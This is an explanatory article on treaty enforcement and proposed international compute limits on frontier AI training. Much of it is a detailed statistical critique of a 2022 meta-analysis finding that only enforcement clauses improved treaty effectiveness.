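# Treaty enforcement and international agreements on frontier AI: what studies of treaty effectiveness imply

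## What are treaty enforcement and AI compute limits?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and states have made more than 250,000 of them. Treaty enforcement is the use of penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, against a state that breaks its treaty promises. Compute limits, a proposed subject for a new treaty, would cap the computation that anyone may use to build a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. They have been proposed because many researchers fear that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe.

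A 2022 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many separate studies, bears directly on that proposal. It found that most treaties outside trade and finance had not achieved their aims, and that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve them. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman concluded from their own result that a future treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort if it has no enforcement mechanism. If they are right, could penalties make an agreement on AI work?

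### From signature to force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference normally takes a two-thirds vote. Governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In the meantime, the state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

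A state accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win domestic approval and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A ratified treaty may not be in force yet, because most treaties take effect only once they have a minimum number of members. The protocol that commits states to abolish the death penalty took effect three months after its tenth ratification, as the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol* explains. A second Vienna convention, on treaties with international organisations, opened for signature in 1986 but was still not in force in October 2026, because it needed 35 states and had 34.

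Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, but it creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A country with a large stock of AI chips would therefore not be bound by a treaty limiting AI training if it declined to join.

### What follows a breach

Inside a country, police and courts deal with people who break the law, but no equivalent exists above states. The closest is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between countries. It cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative, and according to the ICJ's *The Court at a glance*, the states involved must have accepted its jurisdiction.

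Most states obey the rulings of the International Court of Justice. When one refuses, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, which can decide on measures to enforce the judgment under Article 94 of the UN Charter. The Council has never used that power, according to Wiheba (2024), in *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court of Justice*. Each of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. UN News' *What is the International Court of Justice and why does it matter?* (2024) recounts the best-known case, in which Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and won. The United States rejected the ruling, and when Nicaragua went to the Security Council, the United States vetoed the resolution. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, are both permanent members, so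 either could block a penalty against itself that needed the Council's approval.

Breaking a treaty can still have consequences. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that sceptics of international law have looked for the wrong kind of enforcement. International law has no army, but states can exclude a lawbreaker from the benefits of cooperation. *Outcasting* finds this practice in regimes as different as world trade and the international post, but acknowledges that exclusion hurts only if membership brings something worth having. A bare ban on large training runs would give its members little except each other's restraint, and the other members could not withdraw that restraint without giving up the ban themselves. Negotiators who wanted a usable penalty would probably have to attach some other benefit to membership or threaten something outside the treaty.

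### Four kinds of clause

Studies of treaty design compare four mechanisms, and only one of them imposes a penalty.

Transparency mechanisms make states share information about themselves. Under the International Health Regulations, each member government submits a yearly assessment of its own readiness for disease outbreaks. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question these self-assessed scores because governments can manipulate them.

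Under an oversight mechanism, an outside party checks whether states are complying. For the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, this is the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly visit nuclear facilities. In *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) compare such inspections to a police patrol, which searches for violations whether or not anyone has reported one.

The same authors say complaint mechanisms work more like a fire alarm, because nothing happens until an aggrieved party complains. Article 41 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets one state complain to the Human Rights Committee, a panel of experts, about another state's conduct. States have to opt in, and the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty counted only 48 that had.

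An enforcement mechanism attaches a specific penalty to a breach. For example, if a World Trade Organization (WTO) member loses a trade dispute and does not correct the breach, the WTO can authorise the injured member to retaliate with trade barriers in proportion to the harm. *Outcasting* (2011), the short version of Hathaway and Shapiro's argument in Opinio Juris, points out that the WTO hears the case and approves the retaliation, but the injured state carries it out.

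In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier described enforcement mechanisms as clauses that provide for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. By that definition, a treaty has an enforcement mechanism if its text includes such a clause, even if no one has ever used it.

States include enforcement clauses in some kinds of treaty more than others, and *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives part of the reason. Trade agreements exchange benefits, so a member that suffers from a breach has both a motive to retaliate and something to withhold. One country gains no comparable benefit when another treats its own citizens well, so human rights treaties rely on reports and complaints instead. In disarmament, a single cheat can endanger everyone, so the parties tend to want independent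 inspection. An agreement on frontier AI would most resemble a disarmament treaty. It is also hard to compare the results of treaties with and without penalties, because they differ in other ways too.

### Compliance without effect

Suppose a country with no large data centres joins a treaty, promises not to train frontier AI models, and keeps that promise every year. Its compliance, meaning how closely its conduct matches the rules, is perfect. But the treaty is completely ineffective there, because the country would not have trained such models anyway.

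A treaty's effectiveness is the change it causes in the outcome it was meant to affect, compared with what would have happened without it. A treaty can also be effective when a state fails to comply. For example, a state might promise to halve its emissions of a pollutant but cut them by only a third. If it would have cut them by a tenth without the treaty, the treaty was at least partly effective even though the state broke it.

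The first situation is common. Koremenos and Raustiala observe that wary governments often negotiate "shallow" agreements that largely restate the status quo, which makes violations rare. A high compliance rate may then reflect a treaty's weak requirements more than its effectiveness. Effectiveness is harder to measure than compliance because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the treaty.

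### Training runs, chips and FLOP

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process data until the model performs well. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model in this way. It takes place on AI chips, specialised processors that work together by the thousand in data centres. Analysts often compare data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

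The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation is a FLOP. (FLOP per second, usually written FLOP/s, is a speed, and the two are easy to mix up.) Guidelines under the European Union's AI Act let developers work out the total from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of peak perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^25 FLOP in thirty days.

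The formula doesn't fully settle what to count. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own language models, includes 32 extra chips that only scored the models' answers during one type of training. A treaty would need an agreed rule for such cases, or two honest governments could report different totals for the same run.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects figures for several well-known models, some from their developers and some estimated by the research group Epoch AI. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, though newer runs may well be larger. The last column below applies the formula to the same 10,000 chips at 40% of peak.

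| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years |

In practice developers use more chips and finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, although a state training in secret on fewer chips might accept a longer one. The total compute used per run has also grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs would reach a limit set at ten times the current largest after about seventeen months.

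A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors a training run. Domestic law has used thresholds to regulate training runs without prohibiting them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and puts extra obligations on its developer, while an American order that required reports above 10^26 FLOP has since been revoked (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Some proposed international agreements would prohibit runs above a certain size.

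### Why the proposals count computation

People who propose these limits worry about what a model can do, which a FLOP total does not measure. They regulate computation largely because it is easier to control. AI chips are physical and expensive, and very few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors can count chips and track where they go. Tests of dangerous abilities are less mature, and they can't be done until the training run has produced a model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally tie permission to evidence that a system is safe, but they judged the science of AI safety too undeveloped for that and used training compute as a stand-in.

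Training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, and none of that computation counts towards the training total. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass needs perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. A developer can also stay under a threshold by reusing parts of existing models. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires, so the threshold has to come down over time to keep covering it.

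Ansari concludes that training compute is still useful as a first screen but inadequate alone. A state could therefore comply fully with a treaty by keeping every training run just below the compute limit, and still end up with the kind of model the treaty was written to prevent.

### Checking and punishing

Scher and Thiergart define verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Examples include counting the chips in a data centre and examining records of what the chips have been doing. Cutting off a violator's supply of new chips would be enforcement, a subject they leave out.

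Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that judge and penalise violations, and the technical measures that check and constrain what happens on the chips. They analyse only the technical measures, and leave open what response to a detected violation would deter violations. They also use "enforcement" for devices such as a switch that disables a chip remotely, whereas in the treaty studies the word covers only penalties. On-site inspection there falls under oversight, which the 2022 meta-analysis did not associate with better results.

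Inspection is still necessary despite that finding, because a secret training run can't be penalized until somebody finds it and can convince other governments that it happened.

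## What did the 2022 meta-analysis of treaties find?

The result favoring penalties over inspection comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer, and Mathieu Poirier, a social epidemiologist, led the research team at York University in Toronto. They took their methods from medicine, where researchers pool many trials of a drug to estimate its average effect, and applied them to treaties on subjects as varied as trade and torture.

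### From 24,096 records to 53 treaties

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out how the team would find, judge and combine studies, six years before it published its results. A public plan makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. The project extended beyond medicine because the "social determinants" of health include armed conflict, the environment, human rights and trade.

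The researchers searched ten databases of academic articles and one of dissertations, with no restriction on language or country. They included dissertations because journals prefer striking results and may never publish a study that finds a treaty made no difference. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the search found 24,096 records and the whole project took ten years.

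Under the protocol, two people independently screened each title and abstract, and pairs of reviewers then read the full text of the remaining studies. To be included, a study had to measure the effects of an international law on countries quantitatively, and 224 studies did. Poirier told Nautilus that only 82 of them reported their results in enough detail to pool. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

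Those 53 treaties are about one in every 5,000 in existence, and they are not a random sample. Researchers had presumably picked them because they were prominent or because good data existed. Poirier and Hoffman also limited the review to treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would also exclude an AI agreement between the United States and China alone.

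### One scale for child labour, trade and pollution

One study may measure child labour as a percentage of children while another measures trade in dollars, and an average of the two numbers would be meaningless. In the protocol, Hoffman and colleagues planned to solve this by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely countries vary on the outcome:

standardised difference = (average for members − average for non-members) / standard deviation

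In an invented example, 12% of children work in 50 countries that joined a treaty and 15% work in 50 countries that stayed out, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 0.3 standard deviations, and it counts as a positive effect because the treaty was meant to reduce child labour. By the protocol's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

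According to Poirier and Hoffman, the team converted results to Z-statistics for the finished analysis. A Z-statistic divides the same gap by its standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to miss the truth through chance. In the example, the standard error is 2 points, so Z = 3/2 = 1.5. A study that found $40 billion of extra trade, with a standard error of $20 billion, has a Z of 2. This lets the team average the two results. Researchers usually call a Z beyond about 2, in either direction, statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

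Z grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. If the child labour study had four times as many observations, its standard error would halve and Z would double to 3, even though the gap would still be 3 points. A high average Z is therefore good evidence that an effect exists, but a negotiator can't use it to judge whether the effect is big enough to be worth the effort.

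### Averaging, comparing and rating the studies

The protocol called for a random-effects meta-analysis, a kind of average that assumes treaties differ in their true effects. Each study gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the study's standard error and τ (tau) is how much the true effects vary between studies. For example, one study might find an effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, and another an effect of 0 with a standard error of 0.2. If τ is zero, the more precise study gets four times the weight. The average is then 0.32, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 0.14 to 0.50. If τ is 0.2, the average drops to 0.25 and the interval widens to between −0.10 and 0.59. The interval now includes zero, so the researchers could no longer conclude that the treaties had any effect. Allowing for variation in the true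 effects is the more cautious approach, and it is the sensible one for treaties as different as the Kyoto Protocol and the Geneva Conventions.

To find out why some treaties did better than others, the team used meta-regression. This treats each estimate as a data point and looks for features that go with larger effects. In simplified form:

effect = a + b₁ × enforcement + b₂ × oversight + b₃ × forum size + …

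"Enforcement" is 1 if the treaty has an enforcement clause and 0 otherwise. b₁ is the estimate of how much larger the effect is among treaties with such a clause, holding the other listed features fixed. Poirier told Nautilus that the team looked at the negotiating venue, the time period, when researchers evaluated a treaty and the methods they used.

None of this can repair a badly designed study, and researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to countries as they assign drugs to patients in a trial. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join a pollution treaty may be the ones that would have cut pollution anyway. The protocol therefore required reviewers to rate each study with ROBINS-I, a checklist for research without random assignment, and to grade the overall strength of the evidence with GRADE. ROBINS-I covers several sources of bias, including confounding, in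 which a third factor such as wealth drives both treaty membership and the outcome. Poirier and Hoffman concluded that the quality and breadth of the evidence "must improve".

### Results in six policy domains

Before seeing the results, Hoffman and colleagues wrote down their prediction that treaties meant to improve national security or the economy would do better than those meant to improve social well-being or the environment. They were right about the economic treaties.

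Trade and finance treaties consistently moved outcomes in the intended direction. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* lists the best performers as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, and the treaties behind the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* reports that the North American Free Trade Agreement increased both foreign investment and trade between industries. Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT also had two of the largest intended effects among studies of social and civil liberties. It was associated with less child labour and with easier migration to new member countries.

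The team found no measurable average effect in the other five domains, which were the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Down To Earth names two environmental treaties as less successful than the trade agreements: the Kyoto Protocol, which required members to cut greenhouse gases, and the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides. The security result matters most for an AI agreement because such an agreement would resemble a disarmament treaty.

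"No measurable effect" means that the confidence interval included zero. Such an interval can also include useful benefits, particularly when there are few studies or they disagree. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this in their briefing, writing that many of these treaties have either not worked or not had enough rigorous study to show that they did. The paper's title uses the blunter phrase "mostly failed". A fair reading is that supporters of treaties in these five domains lack the evidence they need. This is a serious problem for them, but it doesn't prove that the treaties did nothing.

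### When outcomes got worse

Some treaties were associated with outcomes opposite to the ones their drafters wanted. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to lower human rights ratings from Amnesty International and more child labour, with no improvement in health. In the same body of research, a trade agreement that was not about children was associated with less child labour.

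Down To Earth also names the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and the American and European human rights conventions among the treaties with negative results. Yun adds the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war.

Studies of the UN Convention Against Torture contradicted each other. One found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing. Another, according to Down To Earth, found that the treaty raised the probability that its signatories practised torture to 15%. The team's explanation was that authoritarian governments may sign for an immediate political advantage. In York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), Poirier extends the idea to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, arguing that a repressive government gets a diplomatic reward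 for signing and faces few consequences if it later ignores the text.

This is a good explanation of why repressive governments join, but a weaker one of why abuses would increase afterwards. For that, signing would have to change something, for instance by easing the foreign pressure that had been limiting the abuse. Otherwise, the bad results might only show that governments with worsening records were more likely to sign. A treaty without penalties does harm if signing relieves pressure, but it may have no effect if these governments simply sign more often.

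A weak AI agreement could produce the same pattern. A government that intended to keep training large models in secret might still sign, since signing would reassure its rivals and have few downsides.

### Penalties and the other three mechanisms

The team then examined four kinds of clause: transparency, oversight, complaint and enforcement. They left trade and finance treaties out of this comparison because trade treaties work and include penalties more often than other treaties do. Including them would have made enforcement clauses look effective merely because those clauses often appear in successful treaties.

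Among the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only those with enforcement mechanisms had significantly better results. Treaties with any of the other three mechanisms did no better than treaties without them. However, the finding about enforcement is based on only two treaties.

The 2016 protocol defined enforcement to include legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming", in which governments or campaigners publicly criticise a violator. The finished study counted only specific sanctions, so its result does not show that a treaty enforced only by public criticism would work.

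In their summaries, the researchers call enforcement the only "modifiable" design choice with the potential to make these treaties more effective. The strongest predictor of success was being a trade or finance treaty, but diplomats trying to stop a war or limit a technology can't choose their policy domain, because the problem determines it. They can still decide whether to include a penalty.

Trade and finance treaties, by contrast, worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, Poirier told Nautilus. One likely reason is that trading partners can retaliate even if the treaty doesn't provide for it. If so, what matters is whether a violator expects to lose something, and a written penalty is one of several ways to create that expectation.

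### Larger effects at signing

Researchers who evaluate a treaty must choose whether to count from when a government signed it, when the government ratified it, or when the treaty entered into force. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the effects were largest in studies that counted from signing, much smaller in those that counted from ratification, and absent in those that counted from entry into force.

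This would be odd if treaties worked mainly through law, since a treaty binds nobody until the last of those dates. Hoffman and Poirier infer that treaties work mainly through "socialization". During negotiations, officials from many governments meet repeatedly, campaigners get involved and newspapers cover the talks, which can change what governments regard as acceptable. Poirier suggested that this process may matter more than enforcing a law several years later.

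The same data would also fit a less interesting explanation, which is that governments start complying before a treaty binds them. Suppose a country signs a pollution treaty in 2000, spends two years closing its dirtiest plants in order to comply, and ratifies in 2003, and the treaty enters into force in 2005. A study that starts in 2000 would record a large fall in pollution, while one that starts in 2005 would find clean air before and after and report no effect. Both would have measured pollution correctly, but the second would miss the effect of the legal obligation, because the government acted in anticipation of it.

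The difference matters for penalties. A penalty could change what governments do before the treaty is in force if they act in anticipation and believe someone will impose it. But if treaties change behaviour only through talk and attention, it is hard to see why a clause that nobody can use until years later would make them more effective.

### Smaller negotiating forums

Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman describe a "suggestive dose-response relationship", in which a treaty's impact shrank as the forum grew. According to Down To Earth, the researchers suspect that bodies with more than 100 signatories produce less effective treaties, while Poirier said that groups of fewer than about five countries seemed to do well.

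The researchers offer several reasons. A large forum that works by consensus has to accommodate its most reluctant members, and each accommodation weakens the text. A handful of countries may also agree from the start, or feel more answerable to one another afterwards.

Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and the WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so this difference may just repeat the trade result. The WTO also fits poorly with the theory about size, because it has more than 160 members and its treaties are among the successes.

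The finding is mildly encouraging for frontier AI. Very few countries have the chips for the largest training runs. An agreement among those few would cover most of the activity that worries people, so negotiators could begin without signatures from 190 countries.

### What the researchers recommend

Hoffman and Poirier start from the view that treaties are expensive. Governments pay for the meetings and lawyers, and diplomats who spend years on a treaty can't spend that time on something else. The 2016 protocol listed four conditions that a proposed treaty should meet. The problem must cross borders to a significant degree, the goal must justify the coercion that a binding agreement involves, there must be a reasonable chance of benefit, and a treaty must be a better way for states to commit themselves than the alternatives.

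The researchers advised governments to be cautious about calls for new treaties outside trade and finance. They also asked for more research funding to find out when each kind of clause helps. Hoffman thought the findings applied immediately to three negotiations then under way, on plastic pollution, pandemics and the International Health Regulations. He expected countries that wanted those treaties to matter to push for enforcement mechanisms in them. He and Poirier warn that a treaty outside trade and finance that has no such mechanism may do harm as well as waste effort.

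## Does the meta-analysis show that only enforcement helps?

Poirier and Hoffman's warning about treaties without penalties relies on a comparison between treaties that had enforcement mechanisms and treaties that did not. The strength of that evidence depends on how many treaties were in each group and how else the groups differed.

### Two treaties against 31

Down To Earth gives the paper's count of enforcement mechanisms by policy domain.

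| Policy domain | With enforcement | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Environment | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| All domains except trade and finance | 2 | 31 | 33 |

The team excluded trade and finance from this comparison, which leaves two treaties with enforcement mechanisms, both environmental, and 31 without. No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the data can't show whether penalties improve security treaties. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless write that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties more effective in all five domains outside trade, which for four of the five is an extrapolation from two environmental agreements.

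Down To Earth does not name the two. The Kyoto Protocol is very probably one of them, since it was in the sample and had a penalty system. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall plus 30%, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But Kyoto is weak evidence that penalties work, because Down To Earth also lists it among the treaties that did less well than the trade agreements. According to *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, the research on environmental agreements in general "remain[s] controversial". Some studies find clear improvements, and others find little except expense.

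The two treaties with penalties are also both environmental, while only three of the other 31 are. Suppose, for illustration, that all five environmental treaties had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, that the other 28 treaties had no effect, and that penalties made no difference to any of them. The two treaties with penalties would average 0.3, and the other 31 would average (3 × 0.3 + 28 × 0)/31, or about 0.03. Penalties would appear to add 0.27, but the whole difference would come from comparing environmental treaties with treaties on subjects such as torture and war.

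A meta-regression can remove this problem by holding the policy domain fixed, but that leaves only two environmental treaties with penalties to compare with three without. There are ten ways to pick two treaties out of five, so the two with penalties would be the two most effective by luck one time in ten. The usual standard for statistical significance is one in twenty, so five treaties, each counted once, can't produce a significant result however well the penalties worked. Using all 33 treaties gives 528 possible pairs, which makes a significant result possible, but only by treating environmental and human rights treaties as interchangeable.

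The trade treaties are much more evenly split, nine with enforcement mechanisms and eleven without. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement made no difference among them. Penalties may still help in other domains, since trading partners can retaliate even when a treaty has no enforcement mechanism. But trade is the only domain with a reasonable number of treaties of both kinds, and it doesn't support the finding.

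With so few treaties, classifying one differently could also change the answer. The European Convention on Human Rights was among the sampled treaties with negative results, and the team evidently classed it as having no enforcement mechanism. The convention's court can order a government to compensate a victim, although one could reasonably call that a remedy and not a penalty. If the team had counted it as enforcement, the enforcement group would have grown from two treaties to three, and one of the three would have had harmful effects.

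### Repeated estimates of the same treaty

The paper's results may seem to rest on more evidence than two treaties because the team counted estimates rather than treaties. One treaty can have several studies, and each study can report several outcomes. The chart in Poirier and Hoffman's briefing gives the number of estimates behind each result.

Extra estimates of one treaty's effects are useful for learning about that treaty, but much less useful for learning about enforcement clauses in general. Similarly, a doctor who gives a drug to two patients and takes each patient's blood pressure ten times has 20 readings but has tried the drug on only two people. Either patient might have recovered for some other reason, and more readings would not help rule that out.

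Statisticians have a standard formula for how much independent information such data contain:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of estimates, m is the number per treaty, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between estimates of the same treaty. With 20 estimates, ten for each of two treaties, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20/5.5, or about 3.6. An analysis that treated the 20 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.3, so a reported Z of 3 should be about 1.3, which is not significant. If the estimates of each treaty were perfectly correlated, the effective number would be two.

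Researchers can correct for this by grouping the estimates by treaty, but the usual corrections work well only with a fair number of treaties in each category. They also commonly drop one treaty at a time to see whether the result holds. Here, that would leave only one treaty in the sample with penalties outside trade.

### Which states join, and which treaties get penalties

Even a large number of treaties would not settle whether only enforcement helps, because states choose which treaties to join. Those choices can produce misleading correlations, called selection effects. Political scientists were arguing about this problem long before the meta-analysis appeared. In a review of research on treaty violation, Beth Simmons wrote that ratification is plainly not random and called the statistical methods for dealing with this "highly imperfect".

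Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how often statistical methods find effects where little or none should exist. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They reran each analysis with membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor added as a placebo variable. If the methods were sound, membership should have been statistically significant at the 10% level in nine or ten of the analyses by chance.

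It passed in about a third of them. Most of these results, 25 in all, would also have met a threshold of 1%. Membership appeared to reduce torture and to raise life expectancy by about 2%. Because trade might really have these effects, Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with a convention that requires licences for trade in endangered species. That treaty appeared to lower infant mortality by about 8% and political instability by 43%. The standard remedies, which adjust for lasting differences between countries or for worldwide trends, did not reduce the number of false results and sometimes added new ones.

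This is a problem for the meta-analysis because the studies it combined face the same difficulty. Averaging reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not an error that all the studies share. If every study overstates the benefit of a treaty by 0.2 standard deviations, the average of 82 studies also overstates it by 0.2, but with a narrower confidence interval. The surprising link between the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and lower child labour looks rather like one of the false results in the placebo test. It may be real, but it needs more evidence.

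Chaudoin and colleagues expect selection to make treaties look better than they are in most cases, because the states most likely to comply are also the most likely to ratify. Human rights treaties may be an exception, since some governments ratify them with no intention of keeping them, as *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes. If so, selection could make environmental treaties look more effective than they are and human rights treaties look less effective. Since both treaties with penalties are environmental, the two errors would together exaggerate the effect of penalties.

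States also choose which treaties will have penalties. Suppose several governments expect to cut a pollutant by 10% because their factories are closing. They can safely agree to a penalty for any country that fails to cut it by 8%. They all meet the target, and the penalty appears to have worked, even though the cuts would have happened without it.

If penalties deterred states that expected to break the rules from joining, treaties with penalties should have fewer members. In *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, Bernauer examined more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 and found that monitoring and enforcement mechanisms had no significant effect on ratification. This is some evidence against the worry that penalties change who joins, but it doesn't address the factory example, in which every government joins because the target is easy.

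Selection can also hide a real benefit. Koremenos (2014) suggests that negotiators may leave a provision out because the situation doesn't call for it. If they reserve penalties for the problems where cheating is most tempting, compliance will be harder to secure in treaties with penalties, and a simple comparison will understate how much penalties help. Two treaties are too few to show which of these biases is larger.

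A selection effect leaves the size of a treaty's effect unknown, but it doesn't show that the treaty does nothing. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued that selection explained much of the apparent effect of governments' commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments abroad. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can "screen and constrain simultaneously". It might attract governments that already intend to comply, and then hold them to their promise when a crisis or an election makes breaking it tempting.

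### What the null result for inspections means

The meta-analysis also found that transparency, oversight and complaint mechanisms were not associated with better results. This doesn't imply that inspections are ineffective, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Mechanism | Estimated benefit | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Yes |
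| Oversight | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.09 to 0.69 | No |

The best guess here is that oversight helps, and the data are consistent with it helping more than enforcement does. Showing that enforcement helps more requires testing the difference between the two effects, which is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28 (Z = 0.7). That is not good evidence that the effects differ, even if one is statistically significant and the other is not.

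Inspections and penalties may also depend on each other. Under Kyoto, expert teams reviewed each country's emissions figures, and a committee could penalize a country only after it was found to have missed its target. If inspection achieves little by itself but makes penalties possible, comparing the clauses separately will attribute the whole effect to enforcement. Two treaties are far too few to distinguish the effect of penalties alone from that of penalties combined with inspection.

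The label "without enforcement" also covers different kinds of treaty. Koremenos argues that an agreement can have real enforcement power even if it leaves out inducements to comply. She points to Simmons's finding that human rights agreements without formal enforcement may encourage enforcement outside the agreement, as when citizens sue their government in domestic courts. If some of the 31 treaties had informal penalties of this kind, the study compared treaties that had written penalties with a group in which some had unwritten penalties and others had none. This would tend to understate the effect of penalties in general, and supporters of enforcement can fairly object to it.

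### Unlike outcomes and an unusual sample

The 2016 protocol allowed for four kinds of outcome: changes in people, such as their health; in places, such as carbon emissions; in products, such as the supply of medicines; and in policies, such as new taxes. Some of these are easier to change than others. A government can pass a law within a year of ratifying a treaty, while life expectancy depends on many things besides the law and may take decades to respond. One group of treaties can therefore look more effective than another because researchers measured an outcome closer to the treaty's text, such as a new law.

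Using Z-statistics adds to the difficulty, because more data means a higher Z. If pollution records are more complete than records of abuse in prisons, an environmental treaty will get a higher Z than a human rights treaty that changed behaviour just as much. Hoffman and colleagues anticipated some of this. They said they would be "liberal" about combining unlike studies, planned to measure how much the results varied, and listed the breadth of outcomes as an important limitation. Measuring the variation is worthwhile, but it can't show whether penalties caused it.

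The 53 treaties are not a random sample either, and even some of the famous ones have been studied little. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* identifies only one earlier quantitative analysis of the effects of adopting that convention, which found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and none for another childhood vaccine. The meta-analysis ranked the same convention as the most harmful treaty in its sample.

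Whether the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides looks successful can depend heavily on a study's method. Down To Earth names it as one of the less successful treaties. The London School of Economics (LSE) reports that ten years after the protocol, emissions in the countries that ratified it were 18% lower than in a comparison group built to resemble them. The same research found reductions of about a fifth under two similar protocols, including one that nobody had studied before, although game theory predicts that such agreements will fail without enforcement. Sofia has no penalties, so it is probably one of the three environmental treaties on the "without" side of the table. If the LSE estimate is right, Sofia did fairly well without penalties, and it is one of the closest available comparisons for a treaty that has them.

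### Is enforcement the "only" choice?

Poirier and Hoffman call enforcement the only modifiable design choice with "the potential to improve effectiveness". "Potential" is a fair word for a result from two treaties, but "only" is overconfident, because that claim would require evidence that the alternatives don't work.

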